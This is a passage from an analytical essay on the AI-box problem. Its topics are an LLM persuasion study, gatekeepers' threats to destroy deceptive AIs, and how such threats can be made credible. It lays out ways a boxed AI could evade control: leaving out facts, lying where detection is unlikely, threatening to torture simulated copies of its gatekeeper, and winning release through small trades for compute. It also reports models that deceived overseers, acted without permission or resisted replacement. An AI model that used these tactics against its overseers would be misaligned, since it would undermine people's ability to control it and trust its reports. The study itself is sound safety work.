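### Persuading without planning around the listener

Present models seem to persuade more crudely than the superintelligence people usually imagine, which works out what would move its gatekeeper and plans the conversation around that. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, in a game where a persuader tries to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals.

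The researchers arranged the facts so that a target who knew everything would choose a proposal the persuader didn't want. To win, the persuader had to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about others, so it needed to know what the target knew and cared about. It could see this information from the start in some games but had to ask or guess in others.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 won | Human persuaders won |
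|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly rational program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| A strictly rational program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| A person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| A person with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| A person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| A person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the program with hidden values, o3 did no better than a persuader who revealed facts at random, because it gave out a lot of information instead of asking for what it needed to know. Yet it was at least as good as humans at persuading people, even when it knew nothing about them. Its lead over humans with hidden values could be due to chance, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

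People were easier to persuade than the program partly because they were more obliging. They volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People with assigned values almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. A gatekeeper who goes along with the persuader, however, risks releasing a dangerous AI.

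The program is a fair model of one kind of resolve. Flattery, authority and emotion had no effect on it, and its choice changed only in response to facts relevant to its existing values. This was enough to defeat o3 when o3 had no information about those values. When o3 had that information, it won about two-thirds of the games by leaving out facts. A gatekeeper who imitates the program should therefore be careful about what the AI can learn about her, and ask what it hasn't told her.

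Moore and colleagues' result makes it harder to extrapolate from present models in either direction. It suggests that AI's success with ordinary listeners depends little on understanding them deeply, so today's persuasion scores are weak evidence that AI is learning to break down a particular person's resistance. But it also means that the ability people fear most in a superintelligence had hardly contributed to those scores. An AI that could both produce information at o3's rate and plan its arguments around its listener might do far better than the trend in present models suggests.

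### Why a resolved gatekeeper remains untested

In the opinion studies, listeners weren't trying to refuse anything. They had volunteered to discuss politics for pay, and they lost nothing by moving a slider. In the donation experiment, no one could give away more than £1. In the 2026 study, the researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI, so listeners had no particular reason to be on guard. The quiz came closest to a real contest, because listeners lost money by following bad advice and had some warning of it. Most of them avoided the wrong answers.

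Changing someone's opinion is also much easier than getting them to do something forbidden. If an AI moved a gatekeeper by 14 points, as it moved these listeners, her estimate of the chance that it was safe might rise from 50% to 64%, still far below the threshold if her rule was to open the box only at 99%. The studies measured how much opinions shift when people have no particular reason to resist, and research on forewarning suggests that a gatekeeper's would shift somewhat less.

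In other ways, the experiments made persuasion easier to resist than it would be for a gatekeeper. Conversations in both of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies ended after at most ten exchanges, but a gatekeeper might talk to the same AI for months. The persuaders could offer only arguments, while a boxed AI might be able to offer a cure for a disease. Every model in these studies was also far less capable than the AI in the argument about boxing. The maintainer who refused Claude Mythos 5's code in July 2026 did face an AI pursuing a specific goal, but that is one case, and the maintainer could inspect the code.

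Researchers could fill the largest gap in the evidence about current AI by running AI-box games in which a real AI has several days to persuade well-paid volunteers to open a pretend box.

Even if a thousand volunteers each had one conversation with the AI and none let it out, the true chance of giving in could still be as high as about 0.3% per conversation. At that rate, a gatekeeper who talked to the same AI a thousand times would have about a 95% chance of letting it out, assuming the risk in each conversation was independent.

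## Whether the threat to destroy the box is credible

A gatekeeper who can't check the AI's answers and doubts her own resolve can still threaten to destroy the AI the first time she catches it lying. If the AI believed her and wanted to survive, it would have a reason to tell the truth, whatever its other goals. The usual rules of the AI-box game bar this threat, so we can learn little from the games about whether it would work.

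The gatekeeper has to carry out the threat only if it fails, and she would then be destroying an AI that may be harmless and may be about to cure a disease. An AI that expects her to back down can ignore the threat.

### Threats that people would rather not carry out

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) separates two things people call threats. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is only announcing what it would want to do in that case. A driver who threatens to ram any car that won't give way would not want to do so when the moment came, so his threat works only if other drivers expect him to do it anyway. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would have a reason to carry out, or would have no choice but to carry out.

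People can sometimes make a threat believable by force of character, even when carrying it out would hurt them too. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* retells a scene from a Joseph Conrad novel about a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives. The London police leave him alone because he always carries some and has convinced them that he would blow himself up if they tried to arrest him. He says he is safe because they believe he has the will to do it. Willpower could likewise help a gatekeeper convince the AI that she would give up a cure to punish a lie.

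Schelling doesn't think a responsible government can rely on looking like a fanatic, and a gatekeeper has the same problem. Her employers presumably chose her for her good judgement, which makes a reckless threat hard to believe. Schelling also warns that an opponent will expect the threatener to think again and offer what his children call "one more chance". His remedy is for the threatener to arrange things so that she can't help reacting, or would suffer badly if she didn't.

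### The gatekeeper's choice after a lie

Suppose the gatekeeper has just caught the AI lying. If she keeps using it, she gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is dangerous. Destroying it is worth 0. If the chance that it is dangerous is p, the expected value of continuing is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Destroying it is therefore better when p exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

If the lie leaves the gatekeeper thinking the AI is 20% likely to be dangerous, continuing is worth minus 12 to her. She will then destroy the box because she wants to, so her threat is credible without any willpower.

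However, an AI she has caught can still talk. If its explanation lowers her estimate from 20% to 8%, continuing is worth 1.2, and she no longer has a reason to destroy it. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments moved opinions slightly further than that, though the participants had no particular reason to resist. She can carry out the threat without resolve only while she stays afraid of the AI. If it can talk her out of that fear, she needs resolve again, either to keep to her rule or to destroy the AI before it can explain.

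She must also have had a reason to keep the AI running before it lied. If she already put the chance that it was dangerous above 1 in 11, she should have destroyed it then. A gatekeeper who thinks the AI is as likely to be dangerous as not should never have switched it on at these stakes. So the lie itself must raise her estimate above 1 in 11. If she started at 5%, a dangerous AI must be at least 1.9 times as likely as a harmless one to tell such a lie. If she started at 1%, it must be at least 9.9 times as likely.

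Some lies are only weak evidence of misalignment, since an aligned AI might also lie to get out and do good sooner. If both kinds of AI would lie equally often, a lie leaves the gatekeeper's estimate at 5% and continuing is still worth 4.5, so destroying the AI would serve only to punish it.

The line also moves with the AI's usefulness. The table keeps the loss at 100 and changes the benefit.

| Benefit if the AI is harmless | Chance of danger above which destroying it is better |
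|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The threat to destroy the box is less credible the more the AI has to offer, and more credible if the gatekeeper has a replacement. Suppose the AI is worth 10 and she could get a benefit of 8 from another, safe source after destroying it. She would then do better to destroy the AI if the chance of danger were above 1.8%.

### The AI's choice

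Suppose survival is worth 10 to the AI, and a lie that nobody catches adds 5. An honest AI gets 10. If it lies, the gatekeeper catches it with probability q and always destroys it if she catches it, so lying is worth 15(1 − q) on average. The AI does better by lying if q is less than one third.

That standard seems easy to meet only because the lie adds just 5. If a successful lie added 90, the gatekeeper would need to catch more than 90% of such lies to deter it, and if it added 990, more than 99%. The threat therefore works better against petty lies than against the lie that would get the AI out. She also has to catch that lie before the AI leaves, because destroying the box afterwards would achieve nothing.

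The one-third figure also assumes that honesty keeps the AI alive. The AI's incentive to be honest depends on how much getting caught raises its chance of destruction. In the next table, an uncaught lie is worth 5 to the AI even if the gatekeeper later destroys it, perhaps because people have already followed its advice, and a caught lie is worth nothing.

| Chance she destroys the AI if she catches no lie | Chance she destroys it if she does | Share of lies she must catch to deter it |
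|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0% | 10% | 83% |
| 90% | 100% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | The threat has no effect |

A gatekeeper weakens her deterrent against lying as much by destroying half the AIs that seem honest as by sparing half the liars she catches. She therefore needs the AI to believe both her threat to destroy it if she catches it lying and her promise to spare it if it seems honest. Schelling describes a two-player game in which one player can get what he wants only by committing himself to both a threat and a promise.

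The gatekeeper's promise to spare an honest AI is hardest to believe when she asks what she most wants to know, which is whether the AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI admitted it, her estimate of the danger would jump to nearly 100%, and she would have every reason to destroy it. The AI would therefore expect to be destroyed if it confessed, but might survive if it lied. Making the threat more severe wouldn't help, so she would have to convince the AI that she would spare it if it confessed.

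### Lies that escape and truths that go unsaid

The threat deters only lies that the gatekeeper has a fair chance of detecting. Suppose honesty is worth 10 to the AI, an undetected lie 15, and a detected lie 0. If she would catch 80% of lies about how a drug will do in next month's trial, but only 5% of lies about what it will do to patients in ten years, then a lie about the trial is worth 3 on average and a lie about the ten-year effects is worth 14.25. The AI will tell the truth about the trial and lie about the later effects. She will see that it was honest about the trial, and may take that as a reason to believe the rest.

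The threat could also silence an honest AI. Suppose the AI has discovered something surprising and true, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the gatekeeper will mistake it for a lie and destroy the box. If surviving is worth 10 to the AI and telling her is worth an extra 1, speaking is worth 0.9 × 11, or 9.9, so it keeps quiet. The findings it holds back will tend to be those that contradict what people already believe, which may be the ones they most need. An honest AI that didn't care about its survival would tell her anyway, but if a misaligned AI didn't care either, the threat wouldn't make it honest.

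Some AIs may not respond to threats. Schelling, writing about diplomats who failed to frighten an Iranian prime minister, compares their task to threatening a new puppy. A threat won't change the behaviour of a listener who can't understand it or can't control himself. A model like Claude Mythos 5, which seems to have wanted only to finish its task, might care about being destroyed only if that would leave the task unfinished. Bostrom's imagined AI, which expects a successor with similar goals, might not mind being destroyed.

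*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) argues that the right incentives could make even a hostile AI answer honestly, but Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

### A pledge to destroy the AI at once

Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the AI-box game in which the AI player loses as soon as the gatekeeper types "AI DESTROYED". The gatekeeper has told her friends that she will type this the moment the game starts. The AI player can send one prepared sentence before she can type anything.

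In the *AI box* thread, LessWrong readers suggested sentences for the AI to say and answered one another as gatekeepers. Many destroyed the AI immediately, but others hesitated. One called it embarrassing that they hadn't yet destroyed an AI that had offered them information. Another, given useful advice by an AI, was certain they wouldn't let it out but hadn't destroyed it either. A third destroyed an AI after it told a joke, then regretted missing the next one.

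This is weak evidence, because the pledge existed only in the story and people had come to the thread to enjoy the replies. It still suggests that curiosity can delay someone who has no intention of opening the box. A pledge to friends is a weak defence against delay, because the friends aren't in the room and would probably forgive a minute's hesitation. With a real AI, one sentence could become a conversation in that minute, and a conversation would probably be more persuasive.

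One participant pointed out that if people really wanted to destroy every AI after one message, they could have a machine do it. Putting a human in charge implies that they want some chance of a different outcome. An AI could likewise treat the gatekeeper's presence as a sign that her mind isn't made up.

The pledge also fails as a deterrent because it is unconditional. An AI that expects to be destroyed whatever it says, as in the last row of the table above, has nothing to lose by lying. The same participant argued that a hostile AI would offer useful information just to look worth keeping, so its helpfulness would be no evidence that it was friendly. The variant tests whether one sentence can stop a person from carrying out her pledge. Testing whether fear of destruction makes an AI honest would require a version in which the AI could survive by being honest.

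### Intending what one would have reason not to do

The gatekeeper who still puts the danger at 5% after a lie would lose 4.5 by destroying the AI, and destroying it wouldn't undo the lie. But if she had sincerely intended to destroy it if it lied, and the AI had known this, it might not have lied. Such an intention would be useful to her, but it isn't obvious that she can have it.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The nation knows that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and that, if the attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention can be right even though carrying it out would be wrong, because the intention would probably prevent a catastrophe without anybody having to act on it.

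Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good person can't form the intention to retaliate. If she accepts that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive, she can't rationally be disposed to do it. She can promise herself that she will, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. To succeed, she would have to change what she cares about, for instance by valuing revenge more than innocent lives. He concludes that it could even be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself in this way.

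The innocent people a gatekeeper would harm by destroying the box are the patients who would lose a cure. If enough of them would die without it, and the AI's lie could do comparable harm, her position is much like the nation's.

*Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) quotes a puzzle in which Kavka later removed the morality from the problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before the afternoon. By then you will have no reason to drink it, and because you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. The gatekeeper's reward for intending to destroy a liar is an honest AI, and she too would receive it before she had to act. But her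 position is better than the drinker's, because if her intention works, the AI won't lie and she will never have to decide whether to destroy it.

The gatekeeper might bluff, and Kavka grants that bluffing usually works. He makes exceptions for a defender who lies badly and for a shrewd opponent who knows the defender well. A far more intelligent AI that has talked to the same gatekeeper for months could easily be that kind of opponent. Holton's answer to temptation, a habit of not reconsidering, might let her carry out the threat, but the AI would have to know she had the habit for the threat to be credible.

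### Triggers, key-holders and public pledges

Kavka mentions that a defender who can't form the intention to retaliate can instead hand control to people who badly want to punish the offence, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares such measures to burning a bridge behind one's own army. An enemy who expected the army to run must now decide how to deal with soldiers who can only fight.

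The gatekeeper could install an automatic trigger that destroys the AI whenever a lie detector flags one of its answers. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading her to be merciful, but she also couldn't step in if the detector was wrong. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of true answers, the trigger has a 63% chance of destroying an honest AI within a hundred answers. Cutting that risk to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000.

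The gatekeeper could make the detector less sensitive, since it has to catch only a little over a third of petty lies to deter them. A detector that catches half of all lies and wrongly flags one true answer in 10,000 would deter petty lies, with about a 1% risk of destroying an honest AI within a hundred answers. It wouldn't deter a lie worth 90 to the AI. That would take a detector that is both very sensitive and very accurate, and no lie detector is known to be either against an AI that deceives for its own reasons.

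The gatekeeper also has to decide what will trigger the AI's destruction. Schelling advises attaching a threat to visible acts and leaving as little as possible to judgement, because once a threat has failed, both sides want to avoid the punishment and will look for a loophole. It may be better, for example, to punish people for carrying weapons than for using them. If the gatekeeper's rule is to destroy the AI when it lies, she and the AI can agree that a false answer was an honest mistake. A rule to destroy it if a trial result differs from its forecast by more than 10% leaves less room for that excuse. But it punishes honest error as harshly as deceit, so an honest AI might refuse to make forecasts.

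Threats of smaller punishments are more credible. To stop a man from kicking a dog, Schelling suggests threatening him with a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it. The gatekeeper could take away a day of the AI's running time for each lie she catches. She would lose little by this, and could show that she meant it by doing it a few times. If a threat to destroy the box works, she never gets to show that she would carry it out. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that someone who has made four successful threats has provided no evidence that she would carry out the fifth.

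Gradual punishment works well against an AI that starts with small lies, but does little against one that behaves perfectly until the lie that frees it. Threatening only destruction is weak against small lies because, as Schelling notes, people can get around a single massive punishment by proceeding in steps too small to trigger it. An AI might slightly distort a hundred answers, none of which seems worth destroying it for.

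A second key-holder could help if that person never talks to the AI and so can't be swayed by its explanation. How much this helps depends on whether either person can destroy the AI alone or both must agree. Suppose each would decide to destroy the AI 90% of the time after catching it in a lie, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to destroy an honest AI. If their decisions are independent and either can act alone, they destroy 99% of the liars they catch and about 4% of honest AIs. If both must agree, those figures fall to 81% and 0.04%. The threat still works reasonably well at 81%, so requiring both is probably better when destroying an honest AI would be a great loss. The second key-holder would need to see the records directly, because otherwise the gatekeeper could decide not to mention the lie.

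A company could also publicly promise to destroy any AI that lies to its overseers. Breaking the promise would damage the company's reputation if customers and regulators were watching, and they would be harder to satisfy than a gatekeeper's friends.

But the pledge, the key-holder or the trigger makes the threat credible only if the AI knows about it, and a sealed AI knows only what people tell it. They have an obvious motive to exaggerate, so to the AI their threat is itself cheap talk. Overseers also give AIs false information by mistake, as in the four incidents Anthropic described, and an AI that learned of this would have reason to doubt a warning about a trigger. Letting the AI inspect the trigger would be more convincing, but would also give a possibly hostile AI a close look at the controls on its box.

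### What developers and governments have done

No developer seems to have threatened to destroy a model for lying and then done so, but companies and governments have withheld or withdrawn models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

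Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a valuable model by shelving it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's earlier description of Astra as "state-of-the-art" in fields including software engineering and cybersecurity.

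This is encouraging for anyone who doubts that a company would act on evidence of deception when it had money to lose. It also fits the gatekeeper's calculation, in which she needs no special willpower to act once the danger seems to outweigh the benefit. But OpenAI lost less than it might seem, because it expected its next models to be even more capable. As in the replacement example, a company can give up one model more easily when another is coming.

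But shelving a model is much milder than destroying it, since a company can keep and study a model it never releases. OpenAI also based the decision on deception that its tests had detected. If a later model wanted to be released and knew this history, it would have a reason to be honest in tests, or to hide its dishonesty better.

In the other prominent case of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. An outside authority can therefore take a leading model away from the company selling it, much as a second key-holder might. But the case is poor evidence about threats to destroy an AI, because both models were back in under three weeks. An AI that knew about it might reasonably expect a withdrawal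 to be temporary.

In November 2025, Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so a company that keeps them can run the model again. One of Anthropic's reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic can still switch a released model off, but destroying it would break the promise, which makes a threat to do so less credible.

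If a boxed AI cared only about the survival of its weights, a promise to preserve them whether or not it was honest would remove the threat's force. It would also remove the AI's motive to lie in order to survive. If a misaligned AI admitted what it was, the gatekeeper could switch it off and store its weights without exposing anyone to it, so she would have little reason to break the promise. The promise would mean much less to an AI that wanted to act in the world, since an AI in storage can't do anything.

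## Threats and promises made by the AI in the box

The AI can threaten the gatekeeper too. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, imagined a boxed AI that has run out of other arguments. It tells the gatekeeper that unless she lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of her and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It will start every copy in the situation she was in five minutes ago, replay her experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks how certain she is that she is outside the box. Slate Star Codex calls this "simulation capture".

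A sealed AI can't hurt anyone outside its box, so to threaten the gatekeeper it has to make her doubt that she is outside. It can claim to be simulating copies of her that have the same experiences she does, and threaten to hurt them unless she lets it out. The threat works only if the AI can make such copies, if she should consider herself equally likely to be the original or any one of the copies, and if she should then act to spare herself.

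### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends the step of dividing one's belief evenly. He imagines that Dr. Evil, in an impregnable base on the moon, plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should surrender.

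Elga argues for dividing belief evenly with a simpler case. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al. If it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. But he now knows that he is Al only if the coin landed heads. He can keep the 10% estimate only if, before he knew that just one of them would wake, he would have thought himself equally likely to be either man.

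Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. If Al would have been 90% sure of being the original, waking up should raise his belief in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started out thinking he was equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. They still consider equal odds a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

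Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that Al can put a number on his chance of being one man and not the other. Al knows the coin's chances, but he has no such information about which man he is. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that no way of dividing the probability is more rational than any other, because the numbers only reflect a person's practical goals. For example, a gatekeeper should bet that she is a copy if she wants as many people in her position as possible to guess correctly, but that she is real if she wants the flesh-and-blood gatekeeper to guess correctly.

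The gatekeeper's AI may be lying, which also gives her a reason for doubt that Dr. Evil lacks. Elga's principle covers only people who exist in the same possible world, so it doesn't tell her how likely it is that the copies exist. How far her doubt protects her depends on the answer to a related puzzle. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. When she wakes, she has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Elga answers one third, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) agrees. Adlam favours a version of the rival answer, one half.

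The table applies both ways of reasoning to an AI that claims to have made a million copies.

| Chance she would give the claim before wondering whether she is a copy | Chance she is a copy, reasoning as for one half | Chance she is a copy, reasoning as for one third |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| One in a million | One in a million | 50% |
| One in a billion | One in a billion | 0.1% |

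In the last column, the AI can overcome almost any doubt the gatekeeper has by claiming more copies, unless her doubt grows as fast as the number claimed. This seems absurd, which is a reason to distrust this way of reasoning when the AI's threat is the only evidence that the copies exist.

Elga isn't fully comfortable with his conclusion either. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his base, all in the same state as his own, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains, and he with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the Earth's fate might depend on "this kind of brain race". In a race with a boxed AI, though, the gatekeeper's side would have more computers. One reader of Armstrong's puzzle suggested pledging that a friendly AI would someday simulate the gatekeeper's situation on a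 vast scale and throw a surprise party for every copy that had refused to release the boxed AI.

### What it would take to make the copies

A million copies of the gatekeeper living through the same five minutes would have about nine and a half years of experience in total, while torturing each for a thousand years would add a billion. If she switched the AI off a minute after hearing the threat, it would have to run each copy at about 500 million times real-time speed to fit in the thousand years. Nobody knows how much computation a conscious mind needs, but a single sealed machine is unlikely to have enough. The AI could avoid this deadline by threatening to torture the copies after escaping some other way, but that should worry her only if she expects it to escape.

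The AI also has to know enough about a person to copy them. Tuxedage and Alexei typed about 13,000 words in their AI-box game, but nobody could reconstruct either of them from the log, because it contains almost nothing about their childhoods or what they physically felt during the game.

The AI might fill the gaps with invented memories, since a copy couldn't check them against the real ones. But Elga's principle would then not apply, because it covers only people whose states feel exactly alike. If the gatekeeper were such a copy, many of her beliefs about the world would be false, as they would be if she were a brain in a vat cut off from the real world. Elga thinks it is reasonable to consider such possibilities very unlikely, even when one's evidence can't rule them out.

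*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) examines two more objections, in a setting where the agents are AIs. The first is that consciousness may be impossible to simulate, so an agent that knows it is conscious knows it is real. The paper argues that this doesn't apply to AI agents. The second is that a capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes the simulation, and the paper argues that this objection fails under some conditions. Armstrong's threat might therefore work better on a gatekeeper that was itself a program, because anyone with its file could run exact copies of it.

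### A gatekeeper who always presses reset

Suppose the AI can make the copies and the gatekeeper thinks she is probably one of them. If she is, typing the command won't open the real box, but it will spare her the torture, so a purely selfish gatekeeper would type it. However, the original has the same thoughts and will presumably make the same decision, which would open the real box. A gatekeeper who cares about the world outside therefore has to ask whether she would accept torture to keep an AI that tortures people from escaping.

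The gatekeeper also has reason to doubt that the AI would carry out its threat. Once she has refused to let it out, torturing the copies gains it nothing, and since she can't see inside the box, it could claim to be torturing them without doing so. The AI's threat therefore has the same credibility problem as her own threat to destroy the box.

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never find himself in one. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would predict that the threat would fail, and the more accurate its copies of him were, the clearer this would be.

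How firm the gatekeeper has to be depends on what the AI could gain or lose by threatening her. Suppose that staying in the box is worth 10 to the AI, freedom is worth 100 and being reset is worth nothing, and that she resets it if a threat fails. A threat that works with probability p is then worth 100p, so the AI does better to keep quiet if it thinks she would give in less than 10% of the time. If it expects her to destroy it anyway, it has nothing to lose and may threaten her however firm she is. It could also wait for a less firm colleague.

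Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this kind of reasoning into functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were also deciding what every accurate copy or prediction of them will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the theory as advice about what to commit to beforehand and calling it "commitment theory".

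The gatekeeper doesn't need to settle that dispute if she is confident that she is real. An AI's threat to torture millions of people is strong evidence that it is dangerous, so she has an ordinary reason to press reset. She needs Yudkowsky's argument only if she seriously suspects that she is a copy.

### Who commits first

In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that the AI predicts what the gatekeeper would do before deciding whether to threaten her. An AI might instead commit itself to threatening every gatekeeper and punishing every refusal, whatever it predicts. With gatekeepers who never give in, this policy would get the AI destroyed and gain it nothing. But the policy may benefit the AI if some gatekeepers give in when they learn of this commitment.

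The AI's commitment can't influence the gatekeeper until she learns of it, and verifying it would take work and could only weaken her position, so she seems to have no reason to check. The AI may also have bound itself to punish anyone who refuses to look, but this would give her a reason to check only if she believed in that second commitment without having checked it. A human gatekeeper has an advantage here, because she couldn't follow a proof about the AI's code even if she wanted to. The AI could likewise decline to find out whether she has bound herself to press reset.

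*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how two sides can end up racing to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve. Both therefore want to do it first, and if both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo points out that "first" depends on how much each side has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

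Suppose the gatekeeper has committed to resetting the AI if it threatens her, and the AI has committed to making its threat and carrying it out, with neither knowing about the other's commitment. The AI makes its threat, she presses reset, and any copies it has time to torture suffer without helping it get out. This outcome is worse for the AI than for her, because she has still kept a dangerous AI in its box.

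DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that a firm and fair policy prevents such crashes by getting the other side to adapt to it, as many people hope. Someone who refuses to let an opponent's policy influence her own, so that nobody can exploit her, can't be confident that the opponent won't do the same. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* similarly argues that any reason the target has for ignoring the threatener's strategy is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's.

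That post proposes giving in to threats at random, but rarely enough that they aren't worth making. With the figures above, the gatekeeper could give in almost 10% of the time and the AI would still not benefit from threatening her. This rule might be sensible in a dispute over money, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to release a hostile AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), looks for ways to make conflicts between incompatible demands less harmful. In its example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource before either can see what the other has done. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not help, because the other side could exploit the promise. One remedy is a surrogate goal, where the target of a threat starts to treat some harmless loss, such as the deletion of a worthless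 file, exactly as seriously as the thing it fears. The threatener can then threaten the file and get the same response, and if the target refuses, only the file is lost. An AI might be able to change its goals in this way, but a person can hardly do so.

### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky also suggested ignoring all blackmail while responding to offers that benefit both sides, though he admitted he couldn't yet derive this rule. The gatekeeper can apply it by asking what the AI would have done if it had no way to influence her. If it would have left the copies alone, or never made them, she is facing a threat. If it would have tortured them anyway because it enjoys it, its proposal to stop in return for something is an offer, however repellent, and refusing on principle would only leave the copies worse off.

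The test requires the gatekeeper to know the AI's motives, and it often gives no clear answer. Suppose the AI has a cure for cancer and will hand it over only in exchange for more computing power. This looks like an offer, but it is a threat to withhold the cure from patients if the AI was built to find cures and would otherwise have handed this one over. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each bound themselves to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

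### Cures for small favours

The AI-box game lets the AI player simply announce a cure for cancer, which avoids the main difficulty in any real bargain, deciding who goes first. If the AI supplies the cure first, the gatekeeper can keep it and leave the box shut, but if she opens the box first, the AI can leave without supplying anything. Yudkowsky's rules also let the AI player use promises of honesty as a tactic. If the player phones outside the game to say that the AI is being honest, the gatekeeper should treat the call as possibly part of the performance.

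*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) imagines a bargain in smaller steps. Astronomers receive a message from space that contains an AI and a friendly greeting. A small government group runs the AI in secret on an isolated computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity. Accepting seems rational, but Hippke and Learned warn that it begins a trade with the AI that "has no clear limit". One night the AI tells a guard that his daughter is dying of cancer and that it can save her in exchange for something small.

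The researchers also have feelings and go home after work, and someone may leak the secret. If the AI has promised cures or salvation, a cult could form around it, and perhaps a majority of the public would want it released. Hippke and Learned ask whether a democratic government should, or even could, resist its own people. A dictatorship might resist longer, but they expect its people to overthrow it eventually.

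The scenario is a story, and its steps don't establish that the AI will eventually get out, since public demand might fade or the cures might stop. But it shows how someone other than the gatekeeper could get the AI released, however resolute she is. It also shows how small favours add up. Twenty-five increases of 10% would give the AI nearly eleven times its original capacity, and it would need computing power to carry out Armstrong's threat. Hippke and Learned still strongly encourage people to read such a message if one arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

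Small trades can work without trust. If an AI wants another favour next month, it has a reason to supply the medical cure it promised this month, and people who want more cures have a reason to return the favour. Release ends that arrangement, because an AI that has left the box may need nothing more from the gatekeeper. She can't sue it for breaking a promise, and she can't confirm that it has bound itself to keep its word unless she can read its code.

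When the AI promises to do something after its release, the gatekeeper should consider it no more likely to do so than if it hadn't promised. A misaligned AI can make the promise as easily as an aligned one, so the promise, like an assurance of safety, doesn't help her tell which she has. The size of the promise matters only if she already has reason to trust the AI.

### Making human promises believable

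The AI has just as much reason to doubt the gatekeeper. If she promises it more computing power or a safe retirement in exchange for a confession, it can't take her to court if she breaks her word. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* lists other obstacles. Developers routinely lie to models to test them. A model can't easily tell whether it is talking to its developer or to a customer pretending to be the developer, and its developer has in some way selected everything it has read.

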